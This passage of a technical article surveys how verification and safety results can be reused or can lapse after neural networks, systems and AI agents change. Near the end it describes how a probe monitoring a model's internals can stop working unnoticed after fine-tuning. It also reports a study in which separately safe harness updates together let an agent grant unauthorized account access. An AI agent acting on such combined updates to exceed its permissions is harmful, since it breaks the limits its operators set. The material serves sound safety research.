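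*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that uses this tree to check a modified network. The tree refers to units rather than weights, so it also divides up the inputs of any other network with the same architecture. Every input belongs to some leaf, so proving all the leaves for the new weights proves the whole property. IVAN therefore starts at the leaves, recomputes the bounds for each one with the new weights, and splits further only where it has to.

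In the paper's example, a proof from scratch takes nine bound calculations, five of them for leaves, so starting at the leaves takes only five. IVAN also measures how much each split improved the bound in the old proof, removes the splits that helped little, and favours the successful ones if it needs to split again. In the example, removing one poor split reduces the number of calculations to three.

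The table shows speedups over verification from scratch on five image classifiers, where a figure below 1 is a slowdown. The figures for quantized networks are based on total times for problems that the ordinary verifier could solve. The figures for random changes, which altered every weight by up to the stated percentage, are averages over 100 properties.

| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random, 2% | Random, 5% | Random, 10% |
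|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, basic | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 8, and it left more of the old tree useful. With random changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues regard the random changes as a stress test, since even the 2% changes alter a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning usually does.

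Most of the time saved came from hard problems. One took 75.5 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, a speedup of 43. IVAN was often slightly slower on easy problems. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it was 9.5 times as fast as verification from scratch with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights.

All of this reuse is safe because IVAN checks every remaining case again. Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old verdict holds without a new check if only the last layer's weights change and the change is small enough. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The limit is the old proof's margin divided by the product of two lengths: that of the vector describing the property and the greatest possible length of the vector entering the last layer. In the toy network, the margin is 0.02, the property's vector has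 length 1, and the two units' outputs form a vector at most 0.54 long, so the size of the change can be up to about 0.037. The theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, whose effects pass through more ReLU units.

### Successors to IVAN

If the new network violates the property, a verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so the order in which it checks the cases affects how long it takes. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method that first checks the leaf of the search tree where the old network had a counterexample. In one example, it finds a new counterexample there almost immediately, with the same units active. The time saved depends on how much the network was modified.

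*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IVAN with a tool called Olive, which ranks the leaves of the old tree by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. Leaves with lower bounds rank higher, and so do deeper leaves, because more splits make the bounds more precise and false alarms rarer. The greedy version of Olive always follows this ranking, while the balanced version sometimes tries other leaves in case the old and new networks differ too much for the ranking to be reliable.

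Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems, using 15 networks made by pruning or quantizing five originals. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed, and about as fast when the property held. This difference is expected because a proof has to cover every leaf, regardless of the order.

Other work reuses records between questions about one unchanged network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) stores the leaves of one search and starts the next search from them, as IVAN does. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores "conflicts", which are combinations of unit states that the verifier has shown can't lead to a violation.

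Suppose a verifier checks whether the toy network's output y can be −0.5 or less when x₁ is at most 0.3. If the first unit outputs zero, y can't be negative, so the verifier can record a conflict, meaning that this case contains no violations. The conflict remains valid for any narrower question, such as the same one with x₁ at most 0.24, but it may not hold for other weights. If retraining added −0.6 to the output, for example, this case would contain violations.

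Elsaleh and colleagues tested the reuse of conflicts on three tasks. The first was to find how much an image can change before a network might classify it differently, which involves repeating the same query with many sizes of change. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In the second, which involved a spacecraft docking system, the verifier split difficult input regions into smaller ones, and reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The third was to find a small set of pixels sufficient to determine a network's answer, and reuse made the final sets only about 0.5% smaller.

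The docking problems came from a loop that retrains a network whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. Within one round, the verifier reuses conflicts from a region when it checks the region's parts. It can't simply reuse them in the next round, because retraining changes the weights and the proof that conflicts remain valid covers only a single network.

### Proof templates

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) introduced proof templates for image classifiers. A proof template is a stored box of intermediate values at a chosen layer. The verifier proves that every combination of values in the box makes the remaining layers give the right class. For a later question, it first calculates bounds up to that layer. If the new bounds lie inside the box, the property is proved and the verifier skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it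 continues as usual.

Like a box in CoVeNN, a template is an assumption of the later layers, and comparing the two sets of bounds discharges it. A template can serve hundreds of questions, whereas a CoVeNN box usually served one, because some properties involve many questions about the same image. For example, a two-by-two-pixel square can lie in 729 places on a 28-by-28 image, and the verifier must show for each place that arbitrary changes inside the square leave the class unchanged. To make a template, it can first prove a different property of the image, that small changes to *all* the pixels leave the class unchanged, and then widen the resulting box as far as it can while the proof for the remaining layers still holds.

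In a five-layer network trained to resist such changes, Fischer and colleagues found that the box for small overall changes contained 61% of the questions about squares at the first layer and 83% at the fifth, even though the two sets of images barely overlap. They suggest this is because later layers respond less to individual pixels and more to what the image shows, and because the over-approximations become larger, so one is more likely to contain another.

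These templates describe how the later layers of one fixed network behave, so changing the weights of those layers can make the templates false. A template remains valid if developers freeze the layers after it and retrain only the earlier ones, though a new question may no longer fit inside the box. FANC, an earlier tool by Ugare and others, adapts templates to approximate versions of a network, such as quantized ones. According to Ugare and colleagues, it handles only certain kinds of property and works with verifiers that can fail to prove a true property. Zhang and colleagues use "template" differently, for the old search tree, which does apply to modified networks.

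### When a template saves time

Making templates and comparing bounds with them also takes time. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup over verification without templates:

S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ × (L − k)/L)

L is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, and ρ is the match rate, the fraction of questions that fall inside a template. c is the overhead as a fraction of ordinary verification time. It includes the time to make the templates, which falls as more questions share them, and the time to compare each question with them, which rises with the number of templates. The formula assumes that every layer takes equally long.

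In a seven-layer network with a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.05, each match saves five-sevenths of the work. With a match rate of 60%, the speedup is 1/(1.05 − 0.43), or about 1.6. With a rate of 5%, it is 0.99, a slight slowdown. The break-even rate is 7%, and even if every question matched, verification would be only about three times as fast. Questions match more often at later layers, but there is less work left to save. At layer 6, a perfect match rate would give a speedup of just 1.1.

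### Why match rates differ

Das and colleagues measured match rates on 12 networks of the same size, six for each of two image sets, trained by six different methods. They used 100 images per network and generated 1,000 questions per image about changes to 1 to 30 random pixels.

They explain much of the variation by counting stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable for a given question if the calculated range of its input doesn't cross zero, so it either always passes its input through or always outputs zero. For an unstable neuron, the verifier has to allow for both cases, which makes its bounds less precise.

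If a question's box lies inside a template, every unit that is unstable for the question is also unstable for the template. Suppose three questions each make two units in a layer unstable. A template that covers all three may have only two unstable units if the questions share the same two, but it has at least six if the units are all different, and its bounds may then be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore calculate the share of "jointly stable" units, those that are stable for at least a chosen percentage of the questions.

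In most networks, this share fell quickly at the first layer as the percentage rose, and few questions matched there. Later layers had more jointly stable neurons and higher match rates. Training also made a large difference. Networks trained to make robustness provable generally had higher match rates than networks trained in the ordinary way or on the most harmful image changes a search could find. Even among the networks trained for provable robustness, match rates at the second layer for handwritten digits ranged from under 60% to about 80%.

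Joint stability is necessary but not sufficient for a widely useful template. On CIFAR-10, two of the networks had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers and still had low match rates. This is possible because two ranges can both lie above zero without one containing the other.

### FastCert

Earlier methods placed templates at fixed layers, usually the second and third. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tests different layers and numbers of templates on 200 sample questions per image. It keeps a template only if the estimated match rate is above the break-even point in the formula.

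They tested it with 750,000 questions per network, 75,000 for each of ten images. The questions came from two programs that group pixels into larger sets, since a proof for a large set also covers its subsets. The table shows some of the results for one of these programs, Calzone, with speedups measured against using no templates:

| Network and training | Match rate, fixed layers | Match rate, FastCert | Speedup, fixed layers | Speedup, FastCert |
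|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch defence, large | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, patch defence, convolutional | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, harmful examples | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, patch defence, large | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In the third row, templates failed at the usual layers but worked well at others. In the last row, they did not help at any layer, and the only loss was the time FastCert spent trying them.

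FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as using templates at fixed layers. Across all 24 combinations of network and bounding method that Das and colleagues tested with Calzone, the average speedup over verification without templates was 1.24 for FastCert and 1.09 for fixed layers. These gains are modest, and they are for questions about a network that hasn't changed.

### Certifying a range of weights in advance

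None of these methods lets a developer retrain a network freely and keep the old conclusion. If a proof covers a range of weights, its conclusion still holds for new weights within that range. In the toy network, the weight w could take any value from 0 to 2.08.

When several weights can change, their permitted ranges have to be safe in combination. Suppose the first unit's output weight, −1, can also change, to −v. The network is then safe if 0.24 × v × w is less than 0.5. Either weight can grow by about 4% if the other stays fixed, but if both grow at once, each can grow by only about 2%. Real networks have many more weights, so no single percentage is safe for all of them. The permitted change depends on the old proof's margin and on how precisely the verifier can bound the combined effect of all the changes.

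In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Wicker (2025) search for the largest connected region of weights in which every network meets a given specification. A developer can then train on any data with any method and preserve the specification by moving the updated weights back into the region. In tests that included fine-tuning foundation models (large general-purpose models), the method performed at least as well as existing methods for limiting forgetting, which offer no guarantee.

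*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning. An engineer marks every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method lists the states where such an action is available, along with the safe alternatives. It then looks for a large box around the current weights such that, for all weights in the box, the network's preferred action is safe in every listed state. To check a box, it uses ordinary bound propagation but lets the weights vary as well as the inputs.

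The agent can then learn a new task. After each update, the program clips any weight outside its range to the nearest end. In the toy network, if an update raised w to 2.2, the program would clip it to 2.08. In two simple grid worlds, one of which requires the agent to avoid holes in a frozen lake, clipping preserved safety on the original task while the agent adapted to another. Methods that only penalise large changes to important weights sometimes failed to preserve safety on the original task.

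The guarantee covers the original task but not hazards that appear only in the new one. Anisimov and colleagues' method also requires a finite set of states, which can come from dividing up a continuous range, and an agent that always takes its preferred action. The method's bounds are looser for deeper networks, which shrinks the box of weights the guarantee covers. If the new task requires weights outside that box, the developer must accept worse performance or find a new proof.

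*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a way to bound the weights that training can produce. The method takes a training set and a learning algorithm, and tracks a range for each weight through every step of training. The final ranges contain all the weights the algorithm could have produced if up to k training examples had been different. If these ranges lie inside a box already certified as safe, all of those networks are safe. In assume-guarantee terms, the bound on training discharges the assumption that the weights lie in the box.

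Occasionally a property holds for all possible weights. Suppose a unit computes e^θ × x, where training sets θ. Since e^θ is always positive, the output rises with x for any θ. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a more complicated type of layer, which it applies to RNA interference, a process by which cells silence genes. Retraining can't break the property, so nobody has to check it again. But the property guarantees only that certain quantities always move in a known direction, and most safety requirements are harder to build into a layer.

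### Tests and probes on large models

Developers of large language models rely mostly on tests because they can't prove much about the networks. A test result describes the tested weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that even well-intended updates can shift a foundation model away from the behaviour its developers wanted.

An old result does limit a new model's failure rate if the two models rarely differ:

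new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the two models' verdicts differ.

If the old model fails on 1% of inputs and quantization changes its output on 0.5%, the new model fails on at most 1.5%. For a classifier, a program can measure how often the output changes without labelled data. But two versions of a language model often word their answers differently, so someone has to judge whether the new answers are acceptable, and it is then simpler to rerun the safety test.

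Testing several versions of a model and releasing whichever one passes gives much weaker evidence than a single planned test. A model that fails on 3% of inputs has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 of 100 independent tests. If a developer fine-tunes ten such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. A sealed result should therefore record how many versions the developer tried, or the developer should test the chosen version again on fresh inputs.

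Some developers also use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, for instance to detect whether it is processing a harmful request. A probe depends on those values still representing the same things in the same way, which behavioural tests don't check.

Suppose a probe on the toy network reads the first unit and gives a warning when its value exceeds 0.4. If someone swaps the two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives the same output for every input. All its test results remain valid, but the probe now reads the wrong unit. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such an exact swap, but the example shows that a model can still pass every old test after a probe on it has stopped working.

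If fine-tuning changes only the layers after the probe, the probe gives the same readings as before for the same input. A probe that detects harmful requests is therefore as accurate as it was on those inputs, but one that predicts what the model will do may become wrong, because the later layers now turn the same internal values into different behaviour. In a language model, the generated text also becomes part of the next input, so after the first changed word the probe may receive internal values that never occurred with the old weights.

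## How can anyone tell that an assumption no longer holds?

When an assumption becomes false, the stored result doesn't change, and its proof still passes every check. To notice the problem, engineers have to find out whether the assumption is still true and know which results depend on it. For example, if some proofs assume that the brakes work well, engineers need to learn when the brakes have worn down, perhaps from a sensor, and they need a list of the proofs that relied on them.

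### Recording what depends on what

A dependency record links each sealed result to everything it relies on: component versions, training and test data, tools, assumptions and other sealed results. When one of these changes, a program follows the links and marks every result that depends on it, directly or through other results. Someone then has to review each marked result, which may still be true.

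Suppose a car brakes for pedestrians using a camera, a detection network and a controller. The camera takes 30 pictures a second, so a pedestrian who appears just after one picture may not be captured for another 33 milliseconds. The network then takes 50 milliseconds to process the picture. Engineers later replace the camera with a sharper one that takes only 15 pictures a second.

| Sealed result | Relies on | After the replacement |
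|---|---|---|
| Detection: the network finds at least 95% of pedestrians in daylight | Network weights, test pictures from the old camera | Needs new tests |
| Delay: news of a pedestrian reaches the controller within 100 ms | Picture rate, network's running time, on-board computer | False, because the delay can reach 67 + 50 = 117 ms |
| Stopping: the car stops in time if the news arrives within 100 ms | Controller code, model of the car, verifier | Not marked |
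| Whole car: it stops in time for at least 95% of pedestrians in daylight | The three results above | Unsupported until detection and delay are settled |

A faster computer that runs the network in 33 milliseconds would bring the delay back to 100 milliseconds. If new tests also confirm the 95%, the claim about the whole car holds again, and nobody has to repeat the proof about stopping.

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed a similar structure for aircraft whose functions share computers. Kelly divides the safety case, an assurance case about safety, into modules. Each module's interface lists the claims it supports, its evidence, its assumptions, and the claims it needs from other modules. When engineers join modules, they write a contract that records which claim meets which need, and which assumptions and evidence they have found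 to be consistent. If a later change to a module leaves the contract intact, they can limit their review to that module.

The record has to include the conditions each argument assumes, because two arguments can each be sound and still be incompatible. In Kelly's example, one module assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C, so the two arguments apply together only at exactly 20°C.

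Kelly also advises that a module should refer to what it needs, such as separated memory, and not to the mechanism that provides it, so that engineers can change the mechanism without changing the argument. This would work for the delay result, which could require a new picture every 33 milliseconds from any camera. But the record for the detection result has to name the camera, because nobody can list all the properties of the pictures that the network relies on. Any new camera model therefore requires new tests.

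*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes contracts with version numbers that change along with the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from its use. A contract for a perception component would specify the format of its output, the units, the coordinate system, how long an observation stays valid, how the component expresses uncertainty, and what it reports when it can't tell. If engineers replaced a component and showed that the new one met the same contract, they would recheck only the evidence that the change affects. A change in how the system turns pictures into objects and relations could invalidate many later claims at once. The paper is a research agenda without experiments, and it lists partial rechecking after an update among the problems that still need better theory.

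*Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes the tracing in more detail. In its system, an AI agent can act only after supplying a proof that the action respects agreed terms. The proofs draw on reusable modules, each with its own conditions. A payment module, for instance, relies on the payment company to reject instructions without the right credentials. If the company changes its access policy, someone can trace that condition to every contract whose proof uses it. The paper adds that this identifies the affected proofs, but the damage from an actual failure also depends on how the modules interact.

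All of these schemes fail if a link is missing. If nobody recorded that the parking system was calibrated for the height of the old camera, a program that follows the links will not mark the parking system.

### What a hash or a signature shows

A dependency record must include a reliable way to detect changes to a file. The specification language Vehicle, described earlier, does this by storing a hash of the network file. A cryptographic hash is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. If a network file's hash matches the one in the sealed result, that file is the one that was verified. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file.

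A file's hash gives no information about the system in which the file is used. If a camera is replaced, the hash of the detection network that processes its images still matches, although the network's test results no longer apply. Similarly, the software that failed on the Ariane 5 rocket was essentially the same as software that had worked on Ariane 4.

An unchanged record can also become false. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a travel system that keeps a list of completed purchases. After a cancellation, an entry is false if it means that the room is still reserved, but true if it means only that the hotel once confirmed the booking. Authenticating the hotel's reply shows who sent it, but not that its contents meet the agreed specification or that the hotel will keep the room. Similarly, a signature on a test report shows which laboratory issued it, but not whether the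 tests resembled real use.

Hashes can also raise false alarms, because editing a comment in a program's source code changes the hash but not what the program does. And a matching file on a disk may not be the program that is running, so the parties in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* use remote attestation, which verifies what software a distant computer is running.

In *Adaptive Domain Models*, Haynes (2026) proposes tying each model update to the evidence for it and to the device that will run it. Before installation, a program would check that the device has the arithmetic and memory on which the evidence depends. The check would cover only circumstances concerning the computer. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.

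### Monitoring assumptions in use

Many assumptions fail without any change to a file. With an underwater vehicle, for example, the water may become murky or a fin may get stuck. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose continuously estimating how likely it is that a proof's assumptions still hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline, using sonar to follow the pipe and avoid obstacles.

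The first step is to work out, in logic, which assumptions the guarantee needs at a given moment:

| Assumption | No obstacle detected | Obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's true state is one for which verification succeeded | Needed | Needed |
| The vehicle responds to commands as modelled | Needed | Needed |
| The measured distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate | Needed | Needed |
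| The measured distance to the obstacle is accurate | – | Needed |
| The detector has not missed an obstacle | Needed | – |
| The detector has not reported an obstacle that isn't there | – | Needed |

(The formula printed in the paper swaps the last two rows, but the explanation next to it supports this version.) Requiring all six assumptions all the time would also be safe, but would often make the confidence needlessly low.

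The second step is to build a monitor for each assumption. Most of these assumptions concern true values that the vehicle can't measure directly. To check that a measured distance is accurate, for example, it would have to know the true distance. Each monitor therefore gives a probability that its assumption holds, based on indirect evidence such as whether the last few movements fit the model. If a monitor is well calibrated, then when it gives a probability of 80%, for example, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.

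The third step combines the monitors' outputs according to the logic. If the guarantee needs two assumptions that hold with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest method multiplies these probabilities to get 0.72. This figure is meant as a lower bound on the probability of safety, because the proof ensures safety whenever its assumptions hold, and the vehicle may well be safe even when one has failed.

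Multiplying the probabilities treats the assumptions as independent, but murky water could make several fail together. If the guarantee needs all of them to hold, the resulting estimate is too cautious. The error is more dangerous when a guarantee needs only one of two redundant sensors to work. If each sensor works 90% of the time, treating them as independent gives a 99% chance that at least one works, but the true chance is only 90% if they always fail together.

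### How well the monitors predicted failures

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. In the first, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to gather speed in a valley and reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. In the second, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds.

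The researchers monitored two assumptions about each system. One was that the system was in a state the proof covered, which for the car meant its starting position and its sensor errors. The other was that the system behaved as modelled. The researchers deliberately violated both assumptions in some runs, for instance by making the hill steeper or by giving the underwater vehicle a 33% chance of a stuck fin.

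The table shows how well each method separated safe cases from unsafe ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the state only | 70% | 80% |
| Monitor of the model only | 67% | 66% |
| Both, multiplied | 78% | 82% |
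| Both, weighted average | 74% | 81% |
| Both, logistic regression | 76% | 83% |
| Both, Bayesian estimate | 76% | 92% |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors running together, whereas multiplication works with monitors that separate teams have built and tuned. The Bayesian estimate separated the underwater cases best, but its probabilities for the car were off by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for multiplication.

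In these experiments, a violated assumption usually led to failure. After a violation, the car was safe in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%, though the underwater results come from just 194 runs. This helps explain why monitoring the assumptions predicted failures. If a proof relies on much stricter assumptions than the system needs, they will often be violated without causing harm, and monitoring them will predict danger poorly.

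### False alarms and missed violations

An overconfident monitor can miss a violation, and an overcautious one raises false alarms. Ruchkin and colleagues retuned their monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily, then grouped the combined outputs into ten bands and compared each band's average confidence with its actual share of safe outcomes. For the underwater vehicle, with outputs combined by multiplication, confidence in the most overconfident band was about 18 percentage points too high before retuning. Afterwards, confidence was too low in every band, by at least about 8 points. But the average error rose from 11 points to 31, so the monitor would also have raised alarms in many more safe situations.

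For the car, retuning multiplication barely helped, and the worst band stayed about 18 points too high. The model monitor's estimates had become more conservative on average, but less conservative when they were at least 90%, the range most likely to reassure an operator. The researchers suggest using such monitors for early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose an assumption fails on one trip in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these failures but raises an alarm on 2% of normal trips. In 100,000 trips, it catches 95 of the 100 violations and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 22 is real. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Slowing down briefly is a minor disruption, but the taxiing monitor described earlier stops the aircraft.

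Zheng and colleagues recommend graded responses, based on an established design called Simplex. A learned controller runs the system as long as the monitored conditions hold. If it proposes an unsafe action, a program blocks or changes that action. If the assumptions themselves fail, a simpler controller takes over, such as one that makes a drone hover. Engineers must verify the simpler controller in advance, and its proof has assumptions too. If the same murky water or stuck fin violates those, switching controllers may not help.

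### Assumptions that no sensor can observe

Some assumptions can't be monitored. Zheng and colleagues explain that an assumption may concern a hidden physical state, future behaviour or information that is unavailable during operation, or it may take too long to check. For example, the emergency-braking assumption that the road becomes clear infinitely often concerns future behaviour.

Sometimes a correct observation supports a conclusion only if another assumption holds. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a program sees that a mailbox is empty. It can conclude that no messages are waiting only if the mail service never deletes a message before the program has processed it. Checking the mailbox again doesn't test this assumption, because the mailbox is empty whether a message was deleted or never existed.

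Engineers can also prove such an assumption from more basic ones, make a named organisation responsible for it, reduce the risk of failure, or accept the risk openly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes labelling each condition in an assurance case with one of these options. For the mailbox, the mail company could commit to keeping unprocessed messages. The label shows whom to ask after a change, but it doesn't make the assumption true.

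Some commitments also have an expiry date, such as a hotel's promise to hold a room until six o'clock. A program can't observe the hotel's intentions, but it can check the time and renew or give up the reservation before then. A sealed result could also carry an expiry date when its assumptions can't be observed directly. For example, if brakes wear slowly and nobody can measure the wear while driving, the record can require an inspection after a fixed number of kilometres.

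### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Dependency records and monitors work only for assumptions that someone has listed. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys how well researchers list them. It extracts 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, dated 2014 to 2024, on the control, verification and run-time protection of systems with physical parts.

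They gave each assumption one or more labels. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned mathematical models, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or the interpretation of sensor data. Assumptions about sensing and interpretation were also rare in support of safety guarantees, although many of those guarantees depend on what a system can perceive. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare too, and most papers treated a network like any other mathematical function. Assumptions about sensors were generally vague. One exception was in a paper by Yang and Ozay, which assumes that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, a condition that a monitor can check by counting.

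Readers can't tell from the survey how many necessary assumptions the papers left out. Li and colleagues note that they may have counted some assumptions about sensors and networks under their broadest label, which covers how a system is represented mathematically, and that authors may omit assumptions to save space. They recommend that authors state limits on sensor noise, delay and missing data, and report how the guarantee changes as sensing gets worse.

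An unstated assumption may first show up as an unexplained failure. If a proof is correct and all its assumptions hold, the failure it rules out can't happen. If that failure does happen while every monitor reports high confidence, then a monitor missed a violation, the proof has a fault, or the proof depends on an assumption that nobody listed. Investigating these failures, and near misses, can reveal missing assumptions.

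Finding unstated assumptions earlier would be better. Li and colleagues cite UACFinder, a 2020 tool that searches design models of medical systems for elements likely to carry unspecified assumptions. Another 2020 method extracts assumptions about the environment from a system's model. But a tool that analyses a model can't find what the model leaves out. Zheng and colleagues propose using language models to suggest missing assumptions from requirements and other documents, though people or independent tools have to check the suggestions.

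Tests on real hardware can reveal what a model omits. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Run-time monitors detected faults that the researchers had anticipated and deliberately introduced. The physical tests also exposed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

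In *Rigorous Assumption Engineering for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ruchkin describes a 2025–2030 project on discovering assumptions, testing them before and during use, and recovering when they fail. The planned tests use small racing cars, underwater vehicles and models of street traffic.

### Official rules on planned changes

Regulators have to decide when a changed product needs a new approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The FDA released final guidance in December 2024, and the version on its website, *Marketing Submission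 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. A retrained network therefore still needs new evidence, but the manufacturer does not need to submit a new application, because the FDA has already reviewed the method for producing that evidence. Certifying a range of weights in advance is different, because the proof covers every network in the range before anyone trains it.

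The EU's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Changes that may call for reassessment include a new operating system or software architecture and any change in the system's intended purpose (Recital 128).

There is an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes to such a system or its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and they appear in the technical documentation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the full sentence in *Article 43*.

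In 2026, the EU changed the Act's definition of a safety component because the old one risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. Under the amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. This can affect whether the reassessment rule applies to a system, so providers need to consult the amended text.

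The FDA's plans and the EU's reassessment rule both concern changes to a product or its purpose. But old test results may also stop applying when the software, its purpose and the approved plan all stay the same, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients.

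## Do separately checked parts of a language-model agent stay safe together?

An agent built on a language model can change a great deal while the model's weights stay the same. The model only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, determines what the model sees and carries out the actions it requests, such as issuing a refund. Several parts of a harness change often:

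- prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task
- memory, which holds facts and lessons from earlier tasks for the harness to retrieve later
- skills, which are reusable procedures for common jobs
- tools, the programs that the model can call, for instance to search a database or transfer money

Some recent agents update these parts themselves, based on how past tasks went. Developers can test each update before accepting it. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether updates that are safe separately are also safe together.

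In the paper's introductory example, an agent follows the rule that everyone on a list of authorised people may access the bank accounts in its memory. One update changes the prompt to add Bob to the list, and another adds an account called BoA to the memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to BoA, because the first doesn't add the account and the second doesn't authorise Bob. With both updates, he can access it.

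In assume-guarantee terms, each test assumed, without stating it, that the rest of the harness would stay the same. The new prompt was tested with the old memory, and the new memory with the old prompt, so accepting both changes makes both assumptions false. The test results are still correct for the combinations tested, but they don't cover the agent now running, which uses the new prompt with the new memory.

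### Testing updates in pairs and triples

Zhang and colleagues used one language model throughout, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. They generated the updates with existing methods for improving agents and didn't design any of the updates to cause harm. For each pair of updates to different parts of the harness, they ran the same request with neither update, with only the first, with only the second, and with both.

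A case was eligible only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and could still do its task with either update alone. If the agent broke a safety rule with both updates, the researchers examined its tool calls and their effects for evidence that the combination was responsible. Three updates give eight configurations, and the agent had to be safe and useful in the seven that didn't combine all three.

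| Benchmark | Pair cases tested | Eligible pair cases | Pair failures | Eligible triple cases | Triple failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking only) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible triple cases, so the researchers left it out of the analysis of triples. The triple failures mean that testing every pair isn't enough either.

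These percentages are a poor guide to how often such failures happen in practice, which Zhang and colleagues did not set out to estimate. All 600 AgentDojo cases use variants of one request, to calculate a refund. They also share one tool update, paired in each case with one of only ten others, so the 22 failures may come from a few underlying interactions. Agent Security Bench is more varied, with 47 tasks for ten kinds of agent in fields such as finance, law and medicine, and its failure rate is much lower.

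Chance may also explain some failures, because a language model can behave differently each time it runs. Suppose an agent broke a safety rule in 1.5% of runs, regardless of its updates. Among cases that were safe in the first three configurations, 1.5% would then fail in the fourth, which is the rate on Agent Security Bench. Examining the tool calls helps to rule out chance. Repeating the runs would have been a more direct check, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so.

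### Why nobody can test every combination

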